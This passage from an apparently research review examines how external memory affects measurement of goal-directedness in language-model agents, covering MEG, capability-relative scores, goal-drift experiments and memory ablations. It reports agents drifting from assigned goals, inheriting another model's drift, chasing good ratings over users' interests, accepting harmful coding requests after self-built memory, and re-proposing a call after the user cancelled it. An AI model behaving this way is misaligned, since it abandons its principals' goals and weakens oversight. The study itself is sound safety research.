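where s′ is the next state, and the predicted policy chooses d with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_t(d | s)). The algorithm then compares the system's average utility with the predictor's. It raises β if the system does better, lowers β if it does worse, and repeats until the two match. Because predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, this procedure finds the best β overall. It requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, so a log of the system's past behaviour isn't enough.

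Moving the store inside the agent can break the Markov assumption. The cloud agent can respond differently to identical usage reports, depending on its notes, so the outside state no longer contains everything its action depends on. If the evaluator still runs the algorithm on the outside state, the algorithm averages over the hidden notes, which gives a score of 0 in the left-or-right example.

The evaluator could restore the missing information by treating the store as part of the environment again. *The act of remembering* formalises this as a "memory-augmented" environment with more observations and actions. The evaluator can then calculate a score, but because this is the model-alone boundary, the score is for a different system from the one they set out to measure.

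Even then, the model has to see everything relevant. In the second example, it can't see the goal when it moves. An evaluator who included the goal in the state at both steps and ran the standard algorithm would get 0.69 for the two decisions together instead of the correct 1.39, because the algorithm would treat the note as unnecessary. Real harnesses that load only part of the store create the same kind of gap between what the model sees and what affects its success.

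The general problem, in which the system sees only part of the state, is much harder. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) studies how to infer rewards from behaviour in this setting. It explains that finding the policy with the highest causal entropy is a convex problem in a Markov decision process, so any local optimum is also global, but that the problem is no longer convex under partial observation. The method includes memory by pairing each state of the world with each memory state, which turns a policy with finite memory into a memoryless policy on a larger problem. The solver handles tens of thousands of states, compared with tens in most earlier work, but guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

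Scale is one obstacle to using this approach for MEG, since even a 16-bit store, enough for two characters of text, multiplies the number of states by 65,536. The local optimum could also bias the score. MEG's predictor has to be the most random policy at its level of utility. If the solver stops at a less random policy, that policy might predict the system too well, and MEG would then overstate the system's goal-directedness.

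The evaluator must also decide how much memory to allow the predictors. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) reports an example in which an agent without memory could collect the full reward only by following the shortest path, so the maximum entropy was 0. With more memory states, the agent could succeed in more varied ways, and the maximum entropy rose until the agent had five. This entropy measures the randomness of the whole process, but the implication for MEG is similar. If the predictors have no memory, following the shortest path may be the only way to succeed and therefore strong evidence of a goal, but it is weaker evidence if they have memory and can succeed in many other ways.

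Researchers who test language models can avoid these difficulties by showing the model its whole environment. Arghal and colleagues, who cite MEG but compare the model's actions directly with optimal ones, gave the model a map of the entire grid at every step, partly to exclude memory as a possible confounder. They had also found that even frontier models performed poorly in partially observable grids, for example by backtracking unnecessarily, which made it hard to separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. Their design is sensible for studying the model alone, but its results can't be extended to an agent that has to rely on notes.

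Xu and Rivera's classifier-based score has a similar problem with memory. In one version, the classifier looks for policies that suit sparse rewards, which depend on only a few states or transitions and should therefore require more planning. The method worked fairly well in small artificial environments, where the most useful feature was whether a policy tended to stay in the same state. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy for a simulated taxi game so that it got stuck in loops, the scores hardly changed. They call their tests of generalisation in that game inconclusive. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on either a few random tokens per text or all of them, as an analogue of sparse and dense rewards. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of model from their internal activations. The labels for this classifier describe how the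 weights were trained, so the score has no obvious way to reflect a goal that exists only in the notes. For policies in an environment, an evaluator could include the notes in the state, as with MEG, but Xu and Rivera leave partially observable settings to future work.

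## Behavioural tests of language-model agents and how they treat memory

Researchers who test language models rarely attempt calculations like MEG's. They state a goal in words and compare the model's behaviour with a simpler standard, such as the best possible move or the model's own performance on easier tasks. The main tests of this kind don't give the model memory that lasts beyond the session. Researchers still have to choose what the model must remember and what the test records for it, and the score depends partly on that choice.

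### Whether a model uses the capabilities it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A model that builds a poor tower of blocks because it can't measure them accurately may still be fully goal-directed. A model that can measure accurately but doesn't bother is less so. Everitt and colleagues object that earlier measures, including MEG, don't separate these two cases. Their score is

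GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

where R is the total reward, π is the model's policy, π₀ acts at random, and the maximum runs over all policies π* with the same relevant capabilities as the model. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Nobody can observe the maximum directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. In their Information Gathering task, the model gets three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A separate subtask tests how well the model can measure by having it estimate the height of one block. A simulation then adds errors of the size found in the subtask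 to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average tower height over 10,000 simulations is their estimate of what the model would reach if it measured as carefully in the main task as in the subtask.

With three blocks, the average height is 15 cm for a random pair and 16.25 cm for the best pair. If the simulation predicted 16.1 cm and the model averaged 15.9 cm, the model would score (15.9 − 15)/(16.1 − 15) = 0.82.

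There are three other main tasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and adds a distracting Wikipedia excerpt to 20% of its updates. The Combined task also hides the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They appeared to fall somewhat short on the Information Gathering and Combined tasks, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that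 it should probably take more measurements, then started building without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level that its measuring ability predicted.

The score is clearly different from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built as well in the larger task as in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building specified towers in isolation but no better than the others at the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of the model. These results describe early-2025 models without extended reasoning. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because those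 models often made up the environment's replies.

### How notes can distort the score

The models had no external memory, and all their readings stayed in the conversation. Suppose an evaluator repeats the test with an agent that keeps notes. Random behaviour earns 0.2 and the agent earns 0.7. Its subtask results predict 0.5 if the evaluator runs the subtasks without notes, and 0.8 if the agent has its notes there too. The same behaviour then gets two scores:

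(0.7 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 1.67

(0.7 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.83

According to Everitt and colleagues, a score above 1 means the evaluator misjudged the agent's capabilities. The score of 1.67 is therefore a sign that the subtasks and the main task were run on different systems, and 0.83 is the meaningful score.

The opposite mismatch is harder to notice. If the agent has notes in the subtasks but not in the main task, where it earns 0.4, its score is (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.33. If the subtasks also excluded notes, the score would be 0.67. An evaluator who saw only the score of 0.33 would probably conclude that the agent wasn't trying very hard.

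The block world shows how such a gap could arise. In a simplified task, an agent picks the taller of two blocks, which are 8.0 and 7.5 cm high. In each of four sessions, it takes four readings of each block. Without notes, it can use only the last four readings of each block, and it picks the wrong block 18% of the time. With a log, it can average all 16 readings of each, and its error rate falls to 3%. The agent takes the same care over each reading with or without the log, but its score depends on when the evaluator lets it use the log. If the evaluator measures its capability in a single session and then allows the log for the main task, the score is (0.97 − 0.5)/(0.82 − 0.5), or about 1.5. If the evaluator allows the log when measuring capability but not for the main task, the score is about 0.7.

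The word "resources" in the definition suggests that a writable file should count towards the maximum whenever the agent has one. An agent that could have logged its readings but didn't would then lose points. This penalty seems right if the agent is the model alone, because writing is one of its actions, but less clearly right if the agent is the model with fixed memory, which can't write anything.

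Everitt and colleagues did check one memory-related effect, whether models did worse in the larger tasks merely because the conversation was longer. They gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block before asking for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation. But the procedure also made the model state an estimate for each block, and those estimates stayed in the conversation while it chose which blocks to use. Some of the improvement might have come from this written record.

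### Comparing each move with the best one

Arghal and colleagues, whose maze with a useless key came up in the discussion of MEG, used a standard that requires no estimate of capability. They calculated the shortest routes through each grid and counted how many of the model's moves followed one. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI, on grids that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, with ten random grids of each kind and ten runs on each grid.

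On average, the model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. The rate fell from 100% in grids without obstacles to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on the details of particular layouts. It always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

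An agent may make a wrong move because it has a mistaken belief about the grid, and not because its goal is weak. To distinguish these causes, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, to reconstruct the grid as the model represents it. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues infer that inaccurate beliefs account for a substantial share of the failures. However, some of the matches must be coincidence, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in open space. Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by editing its activations, but this worked only when they edited every layer at once, so they haven't yet shown that the model acts on the representation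 the probe finds.

Arghal and colleagues settled on fully visible grids, partly to exclude memory. They had earlier tried hiding the grid under fog that cleared within three squares of the model's position, and they gave the model all its past positions and moves. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Setting its reasoning effort to high didn't help, and neither did including its reasoning from earlier steps. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model in late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Both models reasoned about the next step from their current position and largely ignored their past actions.

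This probably isn't a failure of memory, although it looks like one. Once the fog had cleared from a square, it stayed visible for the rest of the run, so a planner using only the current display could have avoided every known dead end. The models had the record they needed and didn't use it, so a file for notes might not have helped them much.

### Whether the goal survives a long run

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context), is either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each available stock is either profitable with high emissions or less profitable with low emissions, so every purchase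 favours one goal over the other. The main drift score is the share of the budget the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus that share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

In one setting, the agent receives news and emails that argue for the other goal but never order it to change. After 30 simulated quarters with a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models tested had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. A more emphatic prompt significantly reduced the drift of every model.

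In another setting, the agent has to pursue profits for a while as a means to reducing emissions, then notice by itself when to switch back. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases didn't drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, but in the hardest version it failed to sell many of the stocks it had bought for profit.

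Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by altering the history in the context window:

- When they replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less. Distance from the instructions was therefore not the main cause.
- When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that models imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.
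- When they emptied the context but left the system prompt and the portfolio alone, longer profit phases no longer led to more drift.

The portfolio is itself a record of the agent's past decisions, stored outside the model. In the last of these tests, the trend disappeared even though the portfolio remained, so the history in the context window seems to have caused the agent's drift.

The goal also stayed in the system prompt throughout, so forgetting it can't explain the drift in this experiment. The model follows the same rule in the thirtieth quarter as in the first, and only the text it responds to changes. Strictly speaking, then, only a system that includes this growing history drifts, not the model alone.

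The newer models in a 2026 follow-up mostly resist this kind of pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulated fund but scored the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (aligned − misaligned)/total

An agent that buys the wrong stocks for five quarters and then replaces them all finishes with a portfolio score of 0. The purchase score used by Arike and colleagues would still include the earlier quarters. The portfolio score therefore penalises an agent less than the purchase score does if the agent corrects itself, for example after rereading its instructions.

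Menon and colleagues also had models take over partway through a run from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted.

| Test | Who produced the earlier history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure | the model itself | almost no drift, except in GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over after 30 quarters of pressure | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drift; GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably return to the goal |
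| Taking over after a 32-quarter temporary goal and ten more quarters | GPT-4o mini | only GPT-5.1 reliably returns to zero drift within ten quarters |
| Experimenters change the system prompt to the opposite goal after 15 quarters | the model itself | Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 keep to the old goal; the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Sonnet switch |

In the third test, most models could identify the goal in the prompt and invested new money correctly, but they didn't sell what GPT-4o mini had bought during its earlier drift. The takeover after 30 quarters was tested on a single GPT-4o mini run. The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting, since models inherited much less drift in a second environment, where the agent ranks emergency-room patients.

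These takeovers resemble a memory swap, except that the borrowed history is in the context window. In the cloud-computing example, a close equivalent of the test with the changed prompt would be to replace the goal in goals.txt with its opposite and leave a long log of the agent's earlier actions beside it. Some models would presumably keep acting in line with the log.

A memory store could reduce drift or preserve it. Each new session starts without the old conversation, which should reduce drift, judging by what happened when Arike and colleagues emptied the context. But the new session then depends on the agent's notes for the goal. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state the goal it was following, which is roughly what a note to the next session would contain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always gave the original goal. GPT-4o mini gave a different or mixed goal in a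 large majority of runs, and a new session starting from such a note would have had no record of the original.

### Exploring when the map is partly hidden

Memory matters more when an agent has to discover its surroundings. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 19-by-21 grids in which the model sees only the 5-by-5 area around itself. The simulator adds what the model sees to a map, and before each move it shows the model the current map and the previous one. The map is in effect an external memory that the model can read but can't write to.

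With this design, the model doesn't have to remember walls, but it has no record of its whole route. It can detect an immediate step back from two successive maps. If it walks in a longer loop through squares it has already uncovered, it will eventually receive a pair of maps it has received before. A model that always responds in the same way to the same input would then repeat the loop forever. It could detect the loop if it had a log of visited squares.

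A low score in such an environment may mean that the agent didn't find the reward or that it found the reward and didn't collect it. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these by calculating the best return available from what the agent has discovered so far. If R_max is the best possible return, R_found the best return from what the agent has discovered, and R its actual return, then

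R_max − R = (R_max − R_found) + (R_found − R)

The first bracket is the loss from poor exploration and the second the loss from poor exploitation.

For an agent that works in sessions, the second bracket includes two kinds of failure. Suppose the cloud agent is looking for a cheaper type of machine, and the best one would save $100 a month. On Monday it finds one that saves $80 and another that saves $50, but it records only the one that saves $50. On Tuesday it picks one that saves $40. Of the $60 it misses, $20 is due to poor exploration, $30 to the incomplete note, and $10 to a poor choice given the note. If the agent is defined as the model together with its changing memory, its exploitation loss is $40, because it had already found the machine that saves $80. If the agent is the model alone, Tuesday's exploitation loss is only $10, and the other $30 comes from Monday's decision about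 what to write.

Several results suggest that language models explore badly even when they don't have to remember anything. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple scripted strategies consistently beat language models on a set of interactive tasks. In one task, models searched for the highest point on a hidden curve. They often settled on a local peak early and made most of their remaining queries near it.

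Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied a related choice in simulated laboratory work. An agent with a fixed budget has to find the best candidate from noisy readings, and can spend each measurement on a new candidate or on retesting a promising one. The five models had no tools and no memory beyond the history in each prompt. Three spent most of the budget on retesting. Another made the opposite mistake on one of the simulated landscapes by trusting single readings, and on that landscape every model ended with a worse choice than a basic scripted strategy.

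The excessive retesting contrasts with Everitt and colleagues' finding that models take too few readings. Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings as a second measure of goal-directedness, because a motivated agent persists. That is reasonable when measurements are unlimited, but when they are limited, every repeated reading leaves fewer for new candidates, so persistence may be a mistake.

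Part of the problem was that the models ran short of new candidates worth trying. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried candidates, the models that had retested too much retested less, and on real protein data two of them made much better choices. The list works much like a well-organised note. An evaluator who counted it as part of the agent would have rated the agent's exploration more highly, even though the model had not changed.

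### Scoring the model and its memory as one system

To score the model together with its changing memory, each of these tests would have to span several sessions, with the context cleared between sessions so that only the store carries information forward. Each run would also need its own store. If 30 runs shared one store, later runs could benefit from earlier ones, and the usual confidence intervals, which treat runs as independent, would be too narrow.

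To apply Everitt and colleagues' test to an agent with external memory, the evaluator should give the agent the same kind of store and the same number of sessions in the subtasks as in the main task. The evaluator would have to clear the store between the subtasks and the main task, or the agent might start the main task with the heights already stored. The test would also need a new subtask in which the agent records information in one session and uses it in another. Otherwise, an agent that takes poor notes despite trying its best would seem unmotivated.

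The grid worlds would need a hidden map and a different standard for the best move. A shortest route calculated from the full map requires knowledge that the agent may never have had. The combined system of model and changing memory should be judged against the best move given everything it has seen since the first session, and the model alone against the best move given its current view and the notes. Suppose the agent discovers on Monday that a corridor is closed but doesn't write this down. If it returns to the corridor on Tuesday, the model alone has made a reasonable move, but the combined system has made an error. The evaluator could read a map in the notes directly, whereas reading one from the model's activations would require a probe. A probe would still be useful for checking whether the model believes the notes.

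The drift experiments would have to move the goal from the system prompt into the memory store, where the agent could reword it. The undisturbed baseline would also need a store, because Arike and colleagues' score is a difference between two runs. The evaluator could then compare the agent's purchases with both the original goal and the current note. If the note has changed from "minimise emissions" to "balance emissions and profits" and the agent buys accordingly, the model, considered alone, is following its instructions perfectly, but the combined system has drifted.

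Exploration tests would have to leave the agent to maintain its own map or history. The scripted strategies used for comparison should work under the same restriction. Otherwise, a script with a perfect record of every reading would beat a forgetful agent even if the agent chose equally well what to explore next.

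## What experiments that add, remove or alter memory have found

A test that spans several sessions shows how well an agent performs with its memory, but not how much the memory contributes. Measuring that contribution requires comparing agents that differ only in what they can remember. Martin and colleagues did this with small reinforcement-learning agents by putting marks in the agents' surroundings and measuring how many internal weights the marks could replace. Researchers have run rougher comparisons with language models, but most of these measure how well an agent performs rather than what goals it pursues.

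### Traces that guarantee something about the past

Martin and colleagues call an observation o an artifact of another observation o′ if seeing o guarantees that o′ came earlier. In symbols, for some earlier time t′,

P(Oₜ′ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1

A reader who sees a folded corner in her book can be sure that she saw the page unfolded earlier. In the cloud example, the $500 line in goals.txt is an artifact of Monday's instruction if it never appears without that instruction. This guarantee fails if the model sometimes writes down a goal nobody gave it, so real notes will usually be artifacts only approximately. Martin and colleagues accept that not all external memory provides such certainty.

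Their main theorem says that an artifact makes part of the past redundant. Let H be a history that contains an artifact and the observation it refers to, and let H′ be the same history without that earlier observation. Then

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

where I is mutual information, so the shorter history predicts the next observation just as well. The proof splits the information in H into the information in H′ plus whatever the removed observation adds to it. The removed observation adds nothing, because the artifact is still in H′ and already determines it. If a history contains artifacts of k different observations, one can remove all k.

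The proof requires the artifact to establish both what the earlier observation was and when it occurred. An undated line in goals.txt would show that the owner gave the instruction but not the day she gave it, which might help predict what she does next.

To test whether an agent uses artifacts as memory, Martin and colleagues define a control called the artifactless copy. It has the same possible observations, actions and rewards as the original environment, and the same connections between situations, but enough added randomness that no observation guarantees that an earlier one occurred. The probability above must be at most 1 − ε for a chosen ε between 0 and 1. For the cloud agent, somebody might occasionally add the $500 line when the owner hasn't asked for it. The choice of ε matters a lot because with ε = 0.01, the line could still be right 99% of the time, and an agent would lose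 very little by relying on it.

The test compares performance with capacity, the number of weights the agent can learn. An agent with capacity C externalises memory if no agent of the same design with capacity C or less performs as well in the artifactless copy. If an agent needs C′ weights to match that performance in the copy, the environment has replaced at most C′ − C weights.

### A grid with and without a path

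In the experiments, an agent searches for a goal in a 13-by-13 grid of cells. Each time it reaches the goal, it gets a reward of 1 and returns to its starting cell. It sees a 24-by-24-pixel image of its own cell and the eight around it. Each cell has its own faint texture, but the agent can't see the walls or the goal. It chooses each move from the current image alone.

Martin and colleagues trained agents with either linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels, or a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a small neural network instead. They ran each combination they tested with 30 random seeds. An agent passed if it did significantly better (at the 5% level) with marks in the grid than a larger agent did without them.

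The table gives the average total reward of the linear agents, which is the number of times they reached the goal.

| Marks in the grid | 16 weights per action | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks (large shapes) | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
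| Fading path left by the agent | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights per action that could not. The visible path replaced up to 48 weights per action, by Martin and colleagues' measure.

Part of this gap may have little to do with memory. Martin and colleagues varied the size of the linear agents by cropping their view, so an agent with 16 weights sees only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels. About 10% of the pixels in a texture are black, so nearly a fifth of such patches would be blank (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). Without a path, the smallest agent had little information about its location. The DQNs all saw the whole image, and the path helped them less. A network with three layers of 16 units reached the goal 4,313 times with the shortest path and 3,658 times without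 it.

### A memory or a hint

The shortest path also contains information that the agent never gathered, because the experimenters drew it knowing where the goal was. This is like an owner writing the answer to a task in the agent's notes. An agent that does well with such a path has been given a hint, whether or not it has remembered anything.

The random path and the landmarks reveal less, and linear agents passed the test with both. Martin and colleagues conclude that the agents weren't merely following paths. But the landmarks helped even though they don't record what the agent did, which suggests that marks may help simply by making places easier to tell apart.

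The definition of an artifact doesn't exclude this. Every run starts in the same cell, so an agent that sees any other recognisable cell must have seen the starting cell earlier. Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every cell an artifact, even in the grid without marks.

The path the agent leaves is much closer to a memory. Whenever the agent moves, the environment draws a thin, patchy line from the old cell to the new one, and the line's pixels disappear at random over time. The agent gets no reward for making or following the line. Martin and colleagues tried this only with linear agents, because the DQN, which learns from a large store of past experiences, couldn't learn a good policy in a grid that kept changing. With 256 weights, the agent passed the test, reaching the goal 7,599 times, compared with 6,434 times for an agent with 400 weights and no path.

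That pass is less convincing than it looks, because the unaided agent happened to do worse with 400 weights than with 256. The agent with the trail made 757 more visits than an unaided agent of its own size. Based on the published standard errors, this gap is about 1.4 standard errors, below the roughly 1.7 needed for significance at the 5% level. The trail also helped no more than the landmarks did at that size. The results are fairly good evidence that a small learner can benefit from marks in its surroundings, but they don't establish whether the agent's own trail helped because it recorded the past.

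The trail also differs from a language model agent's notes because it is created automatically as the agent moves. A language model chooses what to write in its notes, so it can leave out the goal or record it incorrectly.

Even if the path clearly reduced the capacity the agent needs, that wouldn't make the agent more goal-directed. The reward is the same in every grid, and the path makes the agent better at getting it. Everitt and colleagues' score would instead count the path among the agent's capabilities and measure how fully the agent uses them.

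### Removing or limiting a language model's memory

Memory experiments on language-model agents usually involve switching a memory system off and counting completed tasks. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) did this with agents that operate phone apps. One of them, Agent-S2, has a short-term memory for the current task and a long-term memory of tips and shortcuts from earlier tasks. Without its long-term memory, Agent-S2 completed 25% of tasks within three attempts, down from 45%. Removing the short-term memory as well left the agent essentially unusable.

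More memory doesn't always help. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business with up to 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history in the model's context, and those with more history did worse. All the agents also had tools for keeping notes, and those with little history used these tools no more than the others. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is now old, and newer models may handle long histories better.

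Both experiments measure competence. An agent that has lost its tips for using an app may be as goal-directed as before, but task success can't show whether it is.

### Keeping at a goal until it is done

A few studies come closer to measuring goal pursuit by testing whether an agent continues until it has completed the task it was given. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told agents to find a set number of items, from 10 to 100, in code repositories. A checker outside the model counted the distinct valid items. The standard harness only executed the model's actions. A second version also prevented the agent from stopping before it reached the target, and a third added a record of the pages searched and the items submitted.

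With GPT-5.4 in one agent framework, the success rate rose from 17% with the standard harness to 78% with the record. In another framework, it rose from 31% to 69%. Preventing the agents from stopping early wasn't enough for them to reach the larger targets reliably, because they kept resubmitting items they had already found. In the first framework, about 66% of submissions were duplicates with the standard harness, compared with none with the record.

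Cai and colleagues measure duplicate submissions separately from stopping early and claiming success. The former suggests that an agent has lost track of what it has submitted, whereas the latter looks more like a weak commitment to the goal, so the two measures are more useful here than a simple success rate. Besides storing information, their harness deleted duplicate submissions and redirected repeated searches to the next unseen page, so it took over some of the decisions. The model and harness together became more persistent, but the model alone may have been as forgetful as before. Each task also took place in a single run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have kept pursuing the goal in a new session.

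Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, studied goals that an agent has to put off. For example, a user might ask it to share slides once they are approved, and the approval might arrive much later among unrelated events. The test covered seven simulated days and 80 decision steps. Their memory system keeps a list of pending intentions, each linked to the events behind it, and deletes an intention once the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it.

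| Model | Memory | Intentions carried out on time | Unwanted actions per 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 43% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retrieval of relevant past events | 60% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | list of pending intentions | 70% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | none | 40% | 19 |
| GPT-4o | list of pending intentions | 59% | 5 |

The GPT-4o comparison isolates the effect of the list better. For Sonnet, the system with the list also stored advice based on an evaluator's feedback about earlier days, which may explain some of the improvement.

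The agents without a memory system still did a good part of what the user had asked, presumably because earlier instructions remained in their context. The list of pending intentions seemed to matter little, possibly for the same reason. When Bei and colleagues discarded all pending intentions at every new event but kept the rest of the system, Sonnet lost only about two points on a 100-point score that penalises both missed and unwanted actions. The published rates imply 81 intentions, so a change in one or two could account for the loss. If the model can work out the goal again from a record of events, deleting the line that states the goal won't remove the goal from the system.

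Memory also led to some badly timed actions. With one general-purpose memory system, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 60% of its intentions on time, up from 48%, but its unwanted actions rose from 46 to 67. In one case, two of the memory systems led Bei and colleagues' agents to propose a phone call too early, and one of these agents proposed it again after the user had cancelled it. An observer who saw only the proposals might conclude that this agent was strongly committed to the call.

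The same data allow a rough version of Martin and colleagues' test. Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, scored 46 out of 100 without the list and 73 with it, while Sonnet scored 52 without it. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't calculate how many weights the list made up for, and the models may differ in more than size.

These results are relevant to whether the model and its memory together pursue a goal over time, but they can't separate the strength of the goal from the ability to act on it. When an agent doesn't carry out an intention, it may have forgotten it, failed to recognise when to act, or given it low priority, and the score is the same in each case.

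### Giving one model another model's history

Experiments can also change which model wrote the memory while keeping the amount the same. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of related tasks and another finish it. The second model received the full history of the earlier sessions in its context window rather than through an external store. The tasks involved online shopping, travel planning and web search.

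Models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history and worse after inheriting a weaker model's. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B completed about 35 percentage points more of the remaining tasks after inheriting the history of the much larger Qwen3.5-27B. The stronger model may simply have left the shopping in a better state, so Choi and colleagues also compared only those runs in which the two histories had the same successes and failures. The effects were smaller but in the same directions.

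They then looked at habits such as the length of search queries and how often a model mentioned checking its work. For each habit, they calculated

shift = (v_swap − v_own) / (v_source − v_own)

where v_swap is the second model's average with the inherited history, v_own is its average with its own history, and v_source is the first model's average. If the first model's queries averaged eight words and the second model's rose from four to seven, the shift would be 0.75. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B talked about budgets and checking almost as rarely as the small model did once it had inherited the small model's history.

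Summarising the history before the swap reduced this copying. It also had opposite effects on success, averaged over the three kinds of task:

| Swap | Full history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| From Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 14.7% |

A file of short notes is more like a summary than a full transcript, so swapping files would probably transfer fewer habits than these experiments did. The notes might still transfer a goal, which can be stated in one line. Choi and colleagues didn't test this, because both models got their goals from the tasks. Their study is about competence and habit, whereas in the simulated investment fund, some models that took over from another model inherited its drift from its goal.

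### When the memory changes what the agent aims for

The strongest evidence that memory affects goals comes from experiments that vary what the memory contains. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each consisted of past actions and their feedback, followed by a new request. The histories made a type of action look successful even though it was wrong for the new case. In customer service, for example, refunds had earned good ratings, and the experiment tested whether the agent would offer one to a customer who hadn't asked.

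In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had scored well before over actions that served the user or the company. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. The weights were fixed, so a model that would otherwise try to help the customer seems to have started aiming for good ratings because of a few lines of history. A simpler explanation is that it copied the action that appeared most often with a high score. An experimenter could test between these explanations by including cases in which a different action would clearly earn the better rating and checking whether the agent switched to it.

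Shao and colleagues also let a coding agent build its own memory. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and stored the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the stored strategies in its context. Nobody had put a harmful goal in the memory, so the strategies probably changed the balance between completing coding tasks and declining harmful ones. However, the study compared this memory with an empty one, and any long text about programming might have had some of the same effect. A control with unrelated notes of the same length would have helped to settle this.

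In Das and colleagues' experiment, the first session left a goal in memory, and a later session with a neutral prompt acted on that goal in 58% of runs, averaged over ten models. The later session never did so when the first session had no such goal. Because it includes this matched control, the experiment is the most direct published evidence that a goal can reach a fixed model through its memory. But the outcome was a single action that the experimenters had specified in advance, and a model that merely follows written instructions would also take it. To show that the later session had a goal, experimenters would need to vary the situation, for example by making a different action the best way to achieve the same end.

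## Whether there is a correct boundary

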